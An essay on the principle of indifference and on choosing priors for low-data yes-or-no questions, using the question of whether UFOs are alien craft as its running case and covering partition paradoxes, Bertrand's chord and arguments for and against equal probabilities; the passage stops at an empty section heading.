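# The principle of indifference and priors for yes-or-no questions with little data, with UFOs as the case

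## What the principle of indifference says and what the UFO question asks

The principle of indifference is a rule for choosing probabilities when evidence is scarce. It assigns equal probability to possibilities when someone has no more reason to believe one than another, so each side of a coin gets one half and each face of a die gets one sixth. Mathematicians have used it since the early eighteenth century. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about it for much of that time, mainly because it can give several answers to the same question and because people keep needing a starting probability for questions with almost no data.

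Someone asked for the chance that some UFOs are alien craft might reply that either they are or they aren't, so it's 50%. A 2023 blog post, *The principle of indifference*, uses this kind of reasoning. It puts theories with no information for or against them at a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and gives the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence as an example, though it also warns that the principle can lead to absurd results. Part of the 50% answer is right. Exactly one of "some UFOs are alien craft" and "no UFOs are alien craft" is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and if there were no reason to favor either, each would be one half. The mistake is to assume that because there are two cases, there is no reason to favor either.

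### Credences, priors and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The philosophy paper *Impermissive Bayesianism* uses 1 for virtual certainty. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking the evidence under discussion into account. It can draw on earlier knowledge. For example, a person's prior for this year's UFO footage can already reflect everything they know about astronomy and old hoaxes.

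Stating the principle exactly requires two more terms. A partition divides the possibilities into cases, exactly one of which is true. For a single sighting, "alien craft" and "anything else" form a partition, and so do "alien craft", "human aircraft" and "anything else". Evidential symmetry holds between two propositions when a person has no more reason to believe either one than the other.

Bayes' rule connects the prior to the credence that should follow the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

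P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The last bracket holds the prior odds. The middle one is the Bayes factor, as the mathematics magazine Plus explains, and multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If a video is ten times as likely to turn up when alien craft are present as when they aren't, the odds become 10 to 99, a credence of about 9%.

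Sandberg (2021), in *UFOs*, applied this rule to footage that the US military had released, after hearing of a friend of a friend whose credence in alien UFOs had jumped from 1% to 50%. For that jump to be rational, the footage would need a Bayes factor of 99. Sandberg put it at 2 at most, and thought even that too generous, because drones and swamp gas explain blurry lights about as well as spacecraft do. With a prior of one in a billion, Sandberg ended at one in 500 million. When the evidence is this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Someone who starts at 50:50 and accepts the same factor of 2 ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, which is more than 300 million times Sandberg's probability.

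Sandberg had reasons for the one in a billion. Intelligent life seemed to him very rare per planet, and if it did exist it would probably have spread across the cosmos and reached us in a way nobody could miss. He also granted that those arguments could be wrong. Others start much higher. In the comments on *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who had shared it defended a probability above 1 in 1,000 that aliens are near Earth, even on the assumption that no UFO sighting is truly remarkable. (That is a slightly different claim from Sandberg's, since aliens could be nearby without causing a single sighting.)

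Evidence can still raise the probability of a claim with a very low prior. Sandberg imagined every television channel showing a green blob that demands to see the UN Secretary-General. He gave this a Bayes factor of 1,000 and arrived at a probability of two in a million, which would have alarmed him enough to ask friends whether they were seeing the broadcast too. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On UFO-as-Aliens Priors*, compares UFO reports with accusations of attempted murder. The prior odds that a random person X tries to kill Y during a particular hour are below one in a trillion, yet courts hear such cases and accept testimony as an important part of the evidence.

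That comparison helps the UFO witness less than it seems to. Most of the trillion comes from specifying one X, one Y and one hour, and a false accusation naming exactly those three is also extremely rare, so the two rarities largely cancel out. We also know that people sometimes attempt murder, whereas whether aliens ever visit is the question in dispute. Hanson's point does hold against anyone who treats a small prior as a reason to ignore the testimony altogether.

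### The principle itself

The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli gave an early form of the rule in 1713, reasoning that each ball in an urn is equally likely to be drawn. A century later, Pierre-Simon Laplace used the rule to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case.

The economist John Maynard Keynes later gave the principle its current name because he found the older "Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason" clumsy. Keynes (1921) states in *A Treatise on Probability* that several alternatives must get equal probabilities "if there is an absence of positive ground for assigning unequal ones". He held that these probabilities depend on what a person knows. Two people with different knowledge can therefore both apply the rule correctly and get different numbers, and a person who learns something new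 may have to abandon equal probabilities.

Roger White, a philosopher who defends the principle, writes it more compactly. Let p ≈ q mean that p and q are evidentially symmetric for some person, and let P be that person's credence. Then:

if p ≈ q, then P(p) = P(q).

If a partition has n cases and each is symmetric with every other, their credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/n. A yes-or-no question has two cases, p and not-p, so if they are symmetric, each has a credence of 1/2.

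White's formula applies only if the propositions are symmetric, and it doesn't determine which ones are. It is a further and much bolder claim that whenever someone lacks evidence, every possibility they can think of is symmetric with every other. A person who answers 50% about UFOs needs either the bolder claim or a particular reason to think that "some are" is symmetric with "none are".

Keynes found the bolder claim in the work of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who gave the sentence "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" a probability of one half because he thought no other value would be reasonable. Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic is then as likely as not to be true for someone who knows no Arabic. He also suspected that Jevons had picked a helpful example, because "positive" suggests an obvious opposite of about equal standing. He doubted that Jevons would have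 said one half for "a Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". The logician George Boole had already rejected one half as the probability that represents complete ignorance, holding that 0/0, an expression with no definite value, represents it better. Keynes concluded that the principle as usually stated gives a necessary condition for equal probability but apparently not a sufficient one. Two propositions can't be equally probable while there is any ground for discriminating between them, but the lack of a known ground doesn't by itself make them equally probable.

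In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) states indifference as a rule about swapping names. If swapping some of the names in a problem leaves everything known about it unchanged, then a statement and its swapped version must get the same probability. For a coin that will land on one of two distinct sides, swapping the names of the sides changes nothing, so heads and tails must each have probability one half. For a book of unknown colour that either is red or isn't, the description contains only one object and one property, so there is no second property to swap with "red". Swanson proves that every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for "the book is red" satisfies the rule, including one half and one in a billion.

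A single added fact can also break the symmetry. Swanson considers a trial that ends in either success or failure. At first, swapping the two outcomes doesn't change what is known, so the rule gives each a probability of one half. Swanson then adds the fact that success is good. Since nothing corresponding is known about failure, the swap now changes what is known, and the rule no longer requires one half or any other number.

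"Some UFOs are alien craft" looks much more like the red book than like the coin. Its negation is a catch-all that covers aircraft, satellites, balloons, clouds, reflections, hoaxes and explanations nobody has thought of. The two sides also differ in form, because a single alien craft among all the unexplained sightings would make the claim true. And hardly anyone who hears the question is ignorant, since people know that stars are far apart and that the great majority of odd lights turn out to be ordinary. These considerations might balance at one half, but showing that would take more of an argument than "either they are or they aren't."

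### Known chances and plain ignorance

The coin example can also mislead because people know a good deal about coins. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that the mechanics of tossing give a positive reason to assign equal probabilities, because the process treats the two sides alike. The principle of indifference requires only that there be no reason to favor either outcome, so it assigns equal probabilities even where nobody knows of such a mechanism.

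White distinguishes the two situations with a pair of urns. One person is about to draw a ball from an urn that they know holds equal numbers of black and white balls. Another is about to draw from an urn of black and white balls in a proportion they know nothing about. The principle gives both people a credence of one half in drawing black. The first person's credence reflects a known fact about the urn, while the second person's rests only on the lack of any reason to expect black rather than white.

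Suppose ten balls drawn from each urn come out black in a row, each going back before the next draw. For the first urn, the credence in black on the eleventh draw should stay at one half, since the contents are known. For the second, most people would begin to suspect that the urn is mostly black. So equal credence on the first draw need not mean equal credence later. A defender of the principle can admit that the two states of mind differ and still hold, as White does, that one half is the right starting credence. His critics reply that no single number is right for the second urn.

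Norton splits Keynes's statement into two parts. The first is close to a truism, that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility to another should not prefer it. The second, which Norton rejects as the source of the trouble, is the assumption that a probability is always the right way to represent that lack of preference.

The principle of indifference suits even the second urn better than the UFO question, because the urn's owner knows that every ball is black or white and can swap the two colours without changing anything else they know.

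### Three propositions about aliens

In February 2026 a podcast host asked Barack Obama, in a round of quick questions, whether aliens are real. "They're real," he answered, adding that he hadn't seen them. PBS's *Obama shuts down alien buzz* reports that after the clip spread, Obama issued a statement separating two questions his listeners had confused. He wrote that the universe is so vast that the odds are good there is life out there, but that the distances between solar systems make it unlikely that aliens have visited. Asked about the remark, Donald Trump told reporters, as DW quotes him, "I don't know if they're real or not", without making clear which question he meant.

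The UFO question can refer to at least three propositions. The first is that alien life exists somewhere. The second, the UFO hypothesis, is that extraterrestrial visitors or their technology cause at least some unexplained sightings. The third is that a named authority will confirm extraterrestrial life or technology by a set date, in which case a UFO confirmation question resolves yes.

Scientists' opinions about whether life exists elsewhere are a poor guide to the rest of the UFO question. According to Durham University's *Do aliens exist?*, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists surveyed in 2024 agreed or strongly agreed that at least basic life likely exists somewhere in the universe. Under 2% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The 86.6% is the share who agreed that such life is likely, not the probability they gave it, and basic life could mean microbes. IBTimes UK's *Did NASA Find Alien Life?*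 describes a later survey, which followed two much-publicised announcements in 2025 about gases on a distant planet and a rock on Mars. Most of the experts did not think it likely that anyone had found life yet.

The prior for life elsewhere is also hard to set, despite the broad agreement. Earth is the only planet where we know life began. The astronomer David Kipping told Scientific American that "we don't have access to the failures", the planets where life might have started and didn't. Earth alone is a poor basis for estimating the odds, because we would find ourselves on a planet where life began whether such planets are common or rare.

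The first two propositions are logically connected, because alien visitors can't exist unless alien life does (leaving aside probes that have outlived their makers). The UFO hypothesis therefore can't be more probable than life elsewhere. If someone assigns a probability of one half to both, the probability of alien visits given that alien life exists is one half divided by one half, which is 1. That person must then accept that if life exists anywhere else, even if only as microbes in another galaxy, some of our UFOs are certainly alien. Anyone who finds this absurd needs to assign the two propositions different priors.

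A question about official confirmation is even less closely tied to whether aliens have visited. Aliens might visit without any government finding out or admitting it before the deadline, and an authority might confirm alien life that has nothing to do with UFOs. The answer also depends heavily on the wording. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) reports a $1,000 bet that NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society will not confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by 31 December 2030. Fossil microbes on Mars would prove that life exists elsewhere, but Shermer would not lose the bet because of them. He could lose it if a radio signal from an intelligent source light years away were confirmed, even if no craft had ever come near Earth.

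The probability of confirmation is therefore the chance that the UFO hypothesis is true and confirmation comes in time, plus the chance that it is false and confirmation comes in time anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the UFO hypothesis has a credence of 1 in 1,000, that confirmation before the deadline is 10% likely if it is true, and that some other discovery has a 0.5% chance of bringing confirmation if it is false. The total is about 0.51%, and only about a fiftieth of it comes from the case where the UFO hypothesis is true. On these numbers, a forecaster should spend most of the effort on Mars rocks, telescopes and the exact terms of the question.

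### Five ways to choose a starting probability

The principle of indifference divides credence evenly over a partition whose cases seem symmetric. Another method treats the event as one trial in a repeatable series, where each trial has the same unknown chance of "yes", and spreads credence over the possible values of that chance. Even a short run of past results can then change the answer. Some philosophers use an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities that is often an interval, instead of a single number. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and argues that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution of any kind. A prior can also come from the content of the claim, so a hypothesis starts lower if it needs many separate things to be true than if it needs few. Forecasters usually look for a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome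 occurred, but there are no past confirmations of alien visitors to count.

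## How the principle gives different answers to the same question

To apply the principle of indifference, someone must first choose a partition of the possibilities, and most questions allow more than one. When two partitions look equally fair but give the same proposition different probabilities, anyone who follows the principle contradicts themselves. Critics have collected examples of this since the nineteenth century.

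### Splitting yes and no

Swanson's example of a book of unknown colour goes back to Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes imagines someone with no evidence about a book's colour. That person has no more reason to think the book is red than that it isn't, so the principle gives "red" a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives one half to "black" and one half to "blue". These probabilities add up to 3/2, but they should add up to at most 1, because a book of a single colour can be at most one of the three.

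Keynes answered the objection that the person isn't ignorant, since they know that one colour rules out another. He said this is knowledge about colours, while the principle only requires ignorance about the book. If the principle applied only to people who also knew nothing about colours, it would have hardly any practical use. He also found a stranger consequence, that everything red is certainly a book. If "A is a red book" and "A is red" each get a probability of one half because there is no evidence either way, then the probability that A is a book, given that it is red, is one half divided by one half, which is one.

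Keynes's next example leads to conflicting answers without using a negation like "not red", which covers many colours. Someone who knows nothing about the size of any country has no more reason to think a man lives in France than in Great Britain, or in France than in Ireland. All three get the same probability, which makes the British Isles twice as likely as France. But the same person also has no more reason to think the man lives in France than in the British Isles, so the principle also makes those two equally likely. Keynes didn't accept that knowing the names of two parts of a place is evidence about how many people live there.

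In 1976 the statistician Glenn Shafer asked whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. With two cases, life and no life, the principle gives life a probability of 1/2. But we could just as well list three cases: life, planets without life, and no planets. Life then gets 1/3, although we have learned nothing new about Sirius. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, generalizes the problem. If we start with two cases and split one of them in two, the probability of the other drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Denœux asks why that probability should depend on how much detail we use to describe the case we split.

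The UFO hypothesis can also be divided in different ways. If the only options are "some UFOs are alien craft" and "none are", the principle gives each a probability of 1/2. A sceptic can divide "none" into four cases: no life elsewhere, only simple life, civilisations that stay at home, and travellers who haven't come here. The UFO hypothesis then gets 1/5. A believer can instead divide "some" into crewed ships only, robot probes only, and both, leave "none" whole, and get 3/4. With m cases on the yes side and n on the no side, the probability of yes is m/(m+n), so the right choice of cases can produce any fraction between 0 and 1.

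The philosopher André Kukla gives an example in which the finer division looks natural. As Statistics How To's *Principle of Indifference / Insufficient Reason* reports it, astronomers have found two Earth-like planets, P and Q, and we have no idea whether life is possible on either. There are four cases: life on neither, on P only, on Q only, and on both. Three of the four include life, so the principle gives a probability of 3/4 that there is life on at least one planet. If we instead ask only whether there is life out there, yes or no, the principle gives 1/2.

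The gap grows with the number of planets. Ten planets give 1,024 combinations, only one of them without life. If each combination is equally likely, the probability of life on at least one planet is 99.9%, before any observations. Spreading credence evenly over the number of planets with life, from none to ten, instead gives 10/11, or about 91%.

### The mystery square

Quantities that vary continuously cause the same trouble, even when their ranges are divided into equal intervals. Suppose we know only that a hidden square is at most 2 feet wide. Its side is either under 1 foot or between 1 and 2 feet, and with no reason to favor either, each gets a probability of 1/2. Its area is at most 4 square feet and may lie between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 square feet, so each of these gets 1/4. But the side is under 1 foot exactly when the area is under 1 square foot, so the same proposition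 has been given probabilities of both 1/2 and 1/4.

Eva's *Principles of Indifference* presents the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1989 version of the puzzle, in which a factory makes cubes with sides up to 2 feet long. Someone who spreads credence evenly over side length gives a probability of 1/2 to a cube having sides of at most 1 foot. These small cubes have volumes of at most 1 cubic foot, out of a possible 8, so someone who spreads credence evenly over volume gives them 1/8.

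Keynes had discussed a similar case, which he took from Johannes von Kries. We know only that the volume of one unit of mass of some substance lies between 1 and 3. It seems as likely to be below 2 as above it. The density is 1 divided by this volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and it seems as likely to be below 2/3 as above it. But a density of 2/3 corresponds to a volume of 1.5, so the volume should be as likely to be below 1.5 as above it. Keynes noted that one could make any point in the range the halfway point by choosing a suitable function of the volume.

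He thought the cause was how we measure. We can rank substances by volume or by density, and physics can use either. But equal steps on one scale aren't equal steps on the other, and nothing in the substance makes one scale the right one for dividing up credence.

The best-known version, which Norton credits to Richard von Mises, concerns a mixture of wine and water that is between a quarter and three quarters wine. The probability that wine makes up at most two thirds of the mixture depends on which quantity we spread our credence evenly over.

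| Quantity with a flat prior | Its range | Values that mean "at most two thirds wine" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine divided by water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 5/8, or 62.5% |
| Wine as a share of the mixture | 1/4 to 3/4 | at most 2/3 | 5/6, or about 83.3% |
| Water divided by wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 15/16, or 93.75% |

The first entry, for example, is the distance from 1/3 to 2 divided by the distance from 1/3 to 3. People usually present the puzzle with only the two ratios. The share of wine is a third scale and gives a third answer, though it might seem a sensible compromise between them.

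### Why a flat density does not stay flat

A short piece of calculus covers all these cases. A probability density is a curve over a scale, and the area under the curve between two points is the probability that the unknown lies between them. A flat density gives equal intervals equal probability. Let X be an unknown quantity with density f_X, and let Y = g(X) be another description of it, where g is smooth and either always rises or always falls. A tiny interval dx on the first scale corresponds to a tiny interval dy on the second. Both describe the same possibilities, so they must carry the same probability:

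f_Y(y) |dy| = f_X(x) |dx|

Dividing by |dy| gives the change-of-variable formula:

f_Y(y) = f_X(x) × |dx/dy|

If f_X is flat, f_Y can be flat only where |dx/dy| is constant, which means the graph of g is a straight line. Converting feet to inches therefore keeps a flat density flat. Squares, reciprocals and logarithms stretch some parts of the scale more than others, so they make a flat density uneven.

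For the mystery square, let L be the side and A = L² the area. A flat density for L between 0 and 2 has height 1/2. Since L = √A, dL/dA = 1/(2√A), and the formula gives A a density of 1/(4√A), which falls as the area increases to 4. The probability of an area under 1 square foot is 1/2, the same as the flat density for L gives for a side under 1 foot. If the density is flat for the area instead, the side has a density of L/2, which favors large squares and gives a side under 1 foot a probability of 1/4.

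A person who picks a flat prior over the side and sticks to it can work out a probability for any range of areas, and all the answers will agree. They contradict themselves if they then put a flat prior on the area as well. The principle permits this because they have no more evidence about one than the other.

### Two flat priors for one unknown rate

The same choice arises for an unknown rate, and there it affects yes-or-no questions directly. Let p be the chance, the same every time, that a trial of some kind gives "yes". For instance, p might be the chance that an unexplained sighting turns out to have an alien cause. If f is the density for p, the probability that the first trial gives "yes" is the average value of p:

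P(yes on the first trial) = ∫ p f(p) dp

Suppose first that p is uniform between 0 and 1. Then f(p) = 1 and the average is 1/2, the familiar answer.

But someone might say that they don't even know the order of magnitude of p. It could be one in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and they have no reason to prefer either. That suggests a flat prior over the logarithm of p, say between one in a million and 1. There are six factors of ten in that range and each gets 1/6. By the change-of-variable formula, the density for p itself is

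f(p) = 1 / (p × ln 1,000,000)

When we multiply by p to take the average, the p cancels:

P(yes on the first trial) = (1 − 0.000001) / ln 1,000,000 ≈ 1/13.8 ≈ 7.2%

Both people say they know nothing about p, but the one using the uniform prior gives "yes" about seven times the probability that the other does. They differ much more about whether p is very small. The uniform prior gives a 0.1% probability that p is below one in a thousand, while the log-uniform prior gives 50%.

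The log-uniform prior also needs a lowest value, because a logarithmic scale extends downward without limit and probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite range. A lowest value of one in a thousand gives an answer of 14.5%, and one in a trillion gives 3.6%. The top of the range matters even more. About nine tenths of the 7.2% comes from values of p between 0.1 and 1, so ruling those values out and spreading credence evenly over the remaining five factors of ten lowers the answer to about 0.9%. If p is the chance that a sighting has an alien cause, many people would want to rule those values out, but that would rely on an opinion about aliens.

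### Looking for a finest partition

A natural defence is to apply the principle only to the most detailed list of possibilities. This works well for coins. Two tosses have four possible outcomes, because a single head can come from either coin. Giving each outcome a probability of 1/4 makes the probability of exactly one head 1/2, which is correct for fair tosses. Applying the principle to the less detailed list of no heads, one head and two heads would give 1/3 instead.

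Norton thinks we find the example persuasive only because we know the coins were tossed. Suppose instead that two coins are on display and we don't know how they got there. If they belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both sides, one head and one tail is very likely. The four cases are more detailed, but they are equally likely only if the way the coins got there makes them so.

Keynes's own repair is similar. He would not apply the principle to two alternatives if we know that one of them splits into two possible, incompatible alternatives of the same form. "He lives in the British Isles" splits into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland", so the principle doesn't apply to "he lives in the British Isles" and "he lives in France". If we define "country" so that no country contains two others, the principle applies again. It also doesn't apply to "this book is red"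 and "this book is not red", because the second splits into black, blue and so on. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of Laplace's definition of probability, uses Keynes's rule to explain why a card drawn from an ordinary pack is a spade with probability 1/4 and not 1/2.

Keynes concluded that his rule prevents us from applying the principle whenever the two alternatives are a proposition and its negation. The principle therefore can't justify giving "some UFOs are alien craft" a probability of one half. To get a different probability from the principle, we would need a list of basic alternatives, which nobody has.

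Continuous quantities have no finest partition. Norton returns to the book cover and treats colour as the wavelength of light, from about 400 to 700 nanometres. Any band of wavelengths can be divided into narrower bands without end. Using single wavelengths doesn't help, because there are infinitely many, so each gets probability zero, and those zeros don't determine the probability of any band.

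One could still assign equal probability to wavelength bands of equal width, however narrow. Then 400 to 500 nanometres is as probable as 600 to 700. But physicists also describe light by its frequency, which in terahertz is about 300,000 divided by the wavelength in nanometres. The first band runs from 600 to 750 terahertz, a width of 150, and the second from roughly 430 to 500, a width of about 70. A flat prior over frequency therefore makes the first band more than twice as probable as the second.

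The mystery square shows the same thing with fewer physical details. Choosing the finer partition doesn't settle the probability that the side is under 1 foot. Eva mentions the suggestion that we should use the four areas because they are a finer partition than the two lengths, which would give 1/4. But we can also divide the length into eight 3-inch intervals. Four of them are under 1 foot, so this even finer partition gives 1/2 again.

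Keynes also considered an 1892 proposal by A. Nitsche to count the smallest intervals that anyone can physically distinguish, which would at least give a finite number. Keynes replied that these intervals don't help if we don't know how many there are, and that if we do know, counting them may just be another conventional scale, like volume or density.

Norton's checkerboard is meant to show that infinity isn't essential to the problem. The board is a diamond of 13 squares. Its five rows have 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, and so do its five columns. Someone has chosen a square and we don't know how. If we are indifferent between the rows, each row gets 1/5. The top and bottom rows are single squares, so each of those squares has a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, which must therefore have at least 2/5. But we have just as much reason to be indifferent between the columns, and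 that gives the middle column 1/5.

This is a real contradiction, though I'd not say it defeats the finest-partition reply by itself.

A defender of the principle can always give each of the 13 squares a probability of 1/13, so that the answers are consistent. But the middle row then gets 5/13 and the top row 1/13, although we don't know whether the chooser picked a square directly or picked a row first. The color spectrum is harder for the defender because it has no basic units, like the squares, that could each get an equal probability.

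Even where a finest partition exists, it can be a poor guide. *On the Principle of Indifference* considers two draws from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. The finest partition is black-black, black-white, white-black and white-white, and the principle gives each a probability of 1/4. After a black ball on the first draw, the probability of black on the second is still 1/2, as it would be after 99 black balls in a row. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that this makes it impossible to learn from experience. He instead gave equal probability to each possible number of black balls drawn, so none, one and two get 1/3 each, and a first black ball raises the probability of a second to 2/3.

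Kukla's planets have the same structure. If the four cases are equally likely, finding life on P leaves the probability of life on Q at 1/2, which is odd for someone who started out unsure whether such planets could support life at all. Carnap's shares avoid this result, but they don't treat the cases in the finest partition as equally likely, and Carnap proved that infinitely many other ways of assigning the shares would also allow learning.

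### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous of these puzzles in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then pick a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points of the circle. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? If the circle has radius 1, each side has length √3, about 1.73. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, go through Bertrand's three answers:

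1. Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let its direction vary through 180 degrees. The chord is longer than a side only when it passes between the two sides that meet there, which are 60 degrees apart. The probability is 60/180, or 1/3.
2. Fix the direction of the chord and slide it across the circle. It is longer than a side when it crosses the middle half of the diameter at right angles to it. The probability is 1/2.
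3. Choose the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. The chord is longer than a side when the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. That inner circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The chord puzzle involves the same mathematics as the mystery square. Let d be the distance from the centre to the chord. The chord is longer than a side exactly when d is less than 1/2. Sliding the chord amounts to a flat prior over d, choosing a midpoint to a flat prior over d², and turning the chord about a fixed end to a flat prior over the angle whose sine is d. Norton also finds the puzzle no deeper than simpler ones about distances and areas.

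Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers is wrong and "none is correct, the question is badly posed." He wanted to exclude every problem with infinitely many alternatives. That would rule out the square, wine and chord problems, but not the book or Sirius problems.

A less drastic reply is to specify how the chord is drawn. Keynes did this by treating the chord as a very thin area, which is a triangle when one end stays fixed and a strip with parallel sides when the chord slides. He argued that these are different problems, so it isn't surprising that they have different answers. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi ask what someone physically throws at the circle. Bertrand's first method fixes one end of the chord on the edge and swings the chord round. Tossing two pebbles onto the edge and joining them is much closer to this than tossing a long stick. The three answers no longer conflict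 once each includes its condition, as in "1/3, if someone draws the chord this way".

They call this the easy problem. The hard one remains after we have settled on a stick, because people can toss a stick in many ways, and even a simple family of tossing methods yields every probability from 0 to 1. Their solution is to apply indifference to the ways of tossing and average over all of them. This moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to decide which ways of tossing count equally, and they describe each toss by the stick's angle and its distance across the circle. A critic could ask why equal steps of distance deserve equal weight. (The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to get a unique answer from the symmetries of the problem instead, and White and Greg Novack have defended the principle itself against puzzles of this kind.)

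Asking how the chord gets drawn also works only if some process draws it. Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) draws on Bertrand's paradox to argue that indifference isn't a rule of reason that holds independently of experience. Its main cases concern people who know all the physical facts about a situation but not which person in it they are, such as someone who learns that an exact duplicate of them exists. No physical process assigned them to one body or the other, so there is no selection method to specify.

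The UFO hypothesis is easier than that in one respect, because whether aliens visit does depend on physical processes. Planets form, life may begin on some of them, and some of that life may learn to travel between stars. But nobody knows the chances at most of these steps, and a flat prior over each chance gives a different answer from a flat prior over its logarithm.

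## The case for equal probabilities

Defenders of the principle answer these contradictions, but they also argue for it directly. White starts from evidentialism, the view that a person's confidence in a claim should depend only on their evidence. Suppose someone admits to having no more reason to believe p than q, yet is 70% confident in p and 30% in q. By their own account, the evidence doesn't favor p, so their extra confidence in p can't come from the evidence. It could come from hope or habit, but neither is a reason to think p is true.

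But the argument shows only that the person shouldn't be more confident in p than in q, or in q than in p. It doesn't show that they should be equally confident, because they might have no settled degree of confidence in either. Novack (2010), in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, therefore states the principle without numbers: if someone has no more reason to believe A than B, and no more reason to believe B than A, their beliefs shouldn't lean toward either. A person who suspends judgment on both claims satisfies this version. To get a probability of one half from it, we must also assume that every belief has a precise probability.

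### From known frequencies to indifference

White also argues that a rule almost everyone follows entails the principle. If 80 of the 100 balls in an urn are black, and someone knows nothing else about the ball they are about to draw, they should be 80% confident that it will be black. More generally, if someone knows that a share x of a group has some feature, and knows nothing else that bears on whether a particular member has it, their credence that this member has it should be x.

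White's proof applies this rule to a group of propositions, with truth as the feature. The group is a partition of n propositions that are all evidentially symmetric for some person.

1. Exactly one proposition in a partition is true, so the person knows that the share of truths in the group is 1/n.
2. Because the propositions are symmetric, the person knows nothing else that bears on whether a particular one of them is the true one.
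3. The frequency rule therefore gives each proposition a credence of 1/n.

Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so the share of truths between them is 1/2, and the frequency rule gives each a credence of 1/2. Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference must therefore reject or restrict the frequency rule.

A critic can restrict the frequency rule and still apply it to urns. The rule might hold only when some process picks a member from a group, as when someone draws a ball from an urn. No such process picks "the book is red" from a set that contains it and its negation. The unrestricted rule also runs into the partition problem. "The book is red" belongs to the set "red", "not red", where half the members are true, and to the set "red", "blue", "another color", where a third are. If both sets met the rule's conditions, the rule would give the claim a probability of both 1/2 and 1/3. So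 White's proof shows that the general frequency rule needs the same protection from the partition problem as the principle of indifference, but it doesn't provide that protection. Also, someone who knows anything that favors "no UFOs are alien craft" can't take step 2.

A related argument starts from objective chances. David Lewis's Principal Principle says that if you know the chance of an event is x, and have no better information about the outcome, your credence in it should be x. In 2017 Hawthorne and colleagues argued that this too implies indifference. Let H be "the coin lands heads", with a known chance x strictly between 0 and 1, and let F be an unrelated claim about which the person has no evidence. Their argument assumes that learning F wouldn't change the credence in H, and that learning only that H and F match (both true or both false) wouldn't change it either. If f is the credence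 in F, then:

P(H given that H and F match) = xf / [xf + (1 − x)(1 − f)]

This equals x only when f is 1/2.

Titelbaum and Hart replied that the assumption about matching is wrong, although many people find it intuitive. Suppose someone has a credence of 50% that a fair coin landed heads and 1% that a claim F is true. If they then learn that the coin landed heads if and only if F is true, they should lower their credence in heads to 1%, because F is probably false and so the coin probably landed tails. Their credence in heads should stay at 50% only if they already gave F 50%, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, defend the assumptions as part of how people ordinarily judge what is reasonable. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) argue that the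 Principal Principle doesn't imply indifference. The critics seem to be right, since ordinary standards can't justify an assumption that holds only for people who already accept the conclusion.

### White's answer to the mystery square

Applied to the hidden square, the principle seemed to give "the side is under 1 foot" both 1/2 and 1/4. White replies that the trouble starts before anyone assigns a probability. His argument uses only claims about what a person has reason to believe:

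1. We have no more reason to believe that the side is under 1 foot than that it is between 1 and 2 feet, and vice versa.
2. We have no more reason to believe that the area is under 1 square foot than that it is between 1 and 2 square feet, and vice versa.
3. "The side is under 1 foot" and "the area is under 1 square foot" describe the same squares, so we have exactly as much reason to believe one as the other (equivalence).
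4. If p is symmetric with q, and q with r, then p is symmetric with r (transitivity). So "the side is between 1 and 2 feet" is symmetric with "the area is between 1 and 2 square feet".
5. A side between 1 and 2 feet means an area between 1 and 4 square feet. So we have no more reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 4 square feet than that it is between 1 and 2.

The last line is absurd, because an area between 2 and 4 square feet is still possible. But the argument doesn't use the principle of indifference, so giving it up wouldn't remove the absurdity. White keeps equivalence and transitivity and concludes that at least one of the two symmetries, for length or for area, is false. Since the principle applies only to symmetric propositions, the square isn't a counterexample to it.

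The same argument works against anyone who divides the UFO question in two ways and treats the options in each as symmetric. Suppose "some UFOs are alien craft" is symmetric with "no UFOs are alien craft", and also with "there is no life elsewhere". By transitivity, the last two are symmetric with each other. But they aren't, because "no UFOs are alien craft" would also be true if the universe were full of microbes, or of civilisations that never travel. So at least one of the two original claims of symmetry must be false.

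White admits that he can't say which of the symmetries in the square puzzle is false. This doesn't make his argument invalid, since a proof can show that a set of claims contains a mistake without showing where. But it makes the principle much less useful, because a person asked about the square still doesn't know whether to answer 1/2, 1/4 or something else. The puzzle was also supposed to be as simple as possible, and if we can't recognise evidential symmetry there, it is hard to be confident that we recognise it in questions about aliens.

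### Novack's alternative

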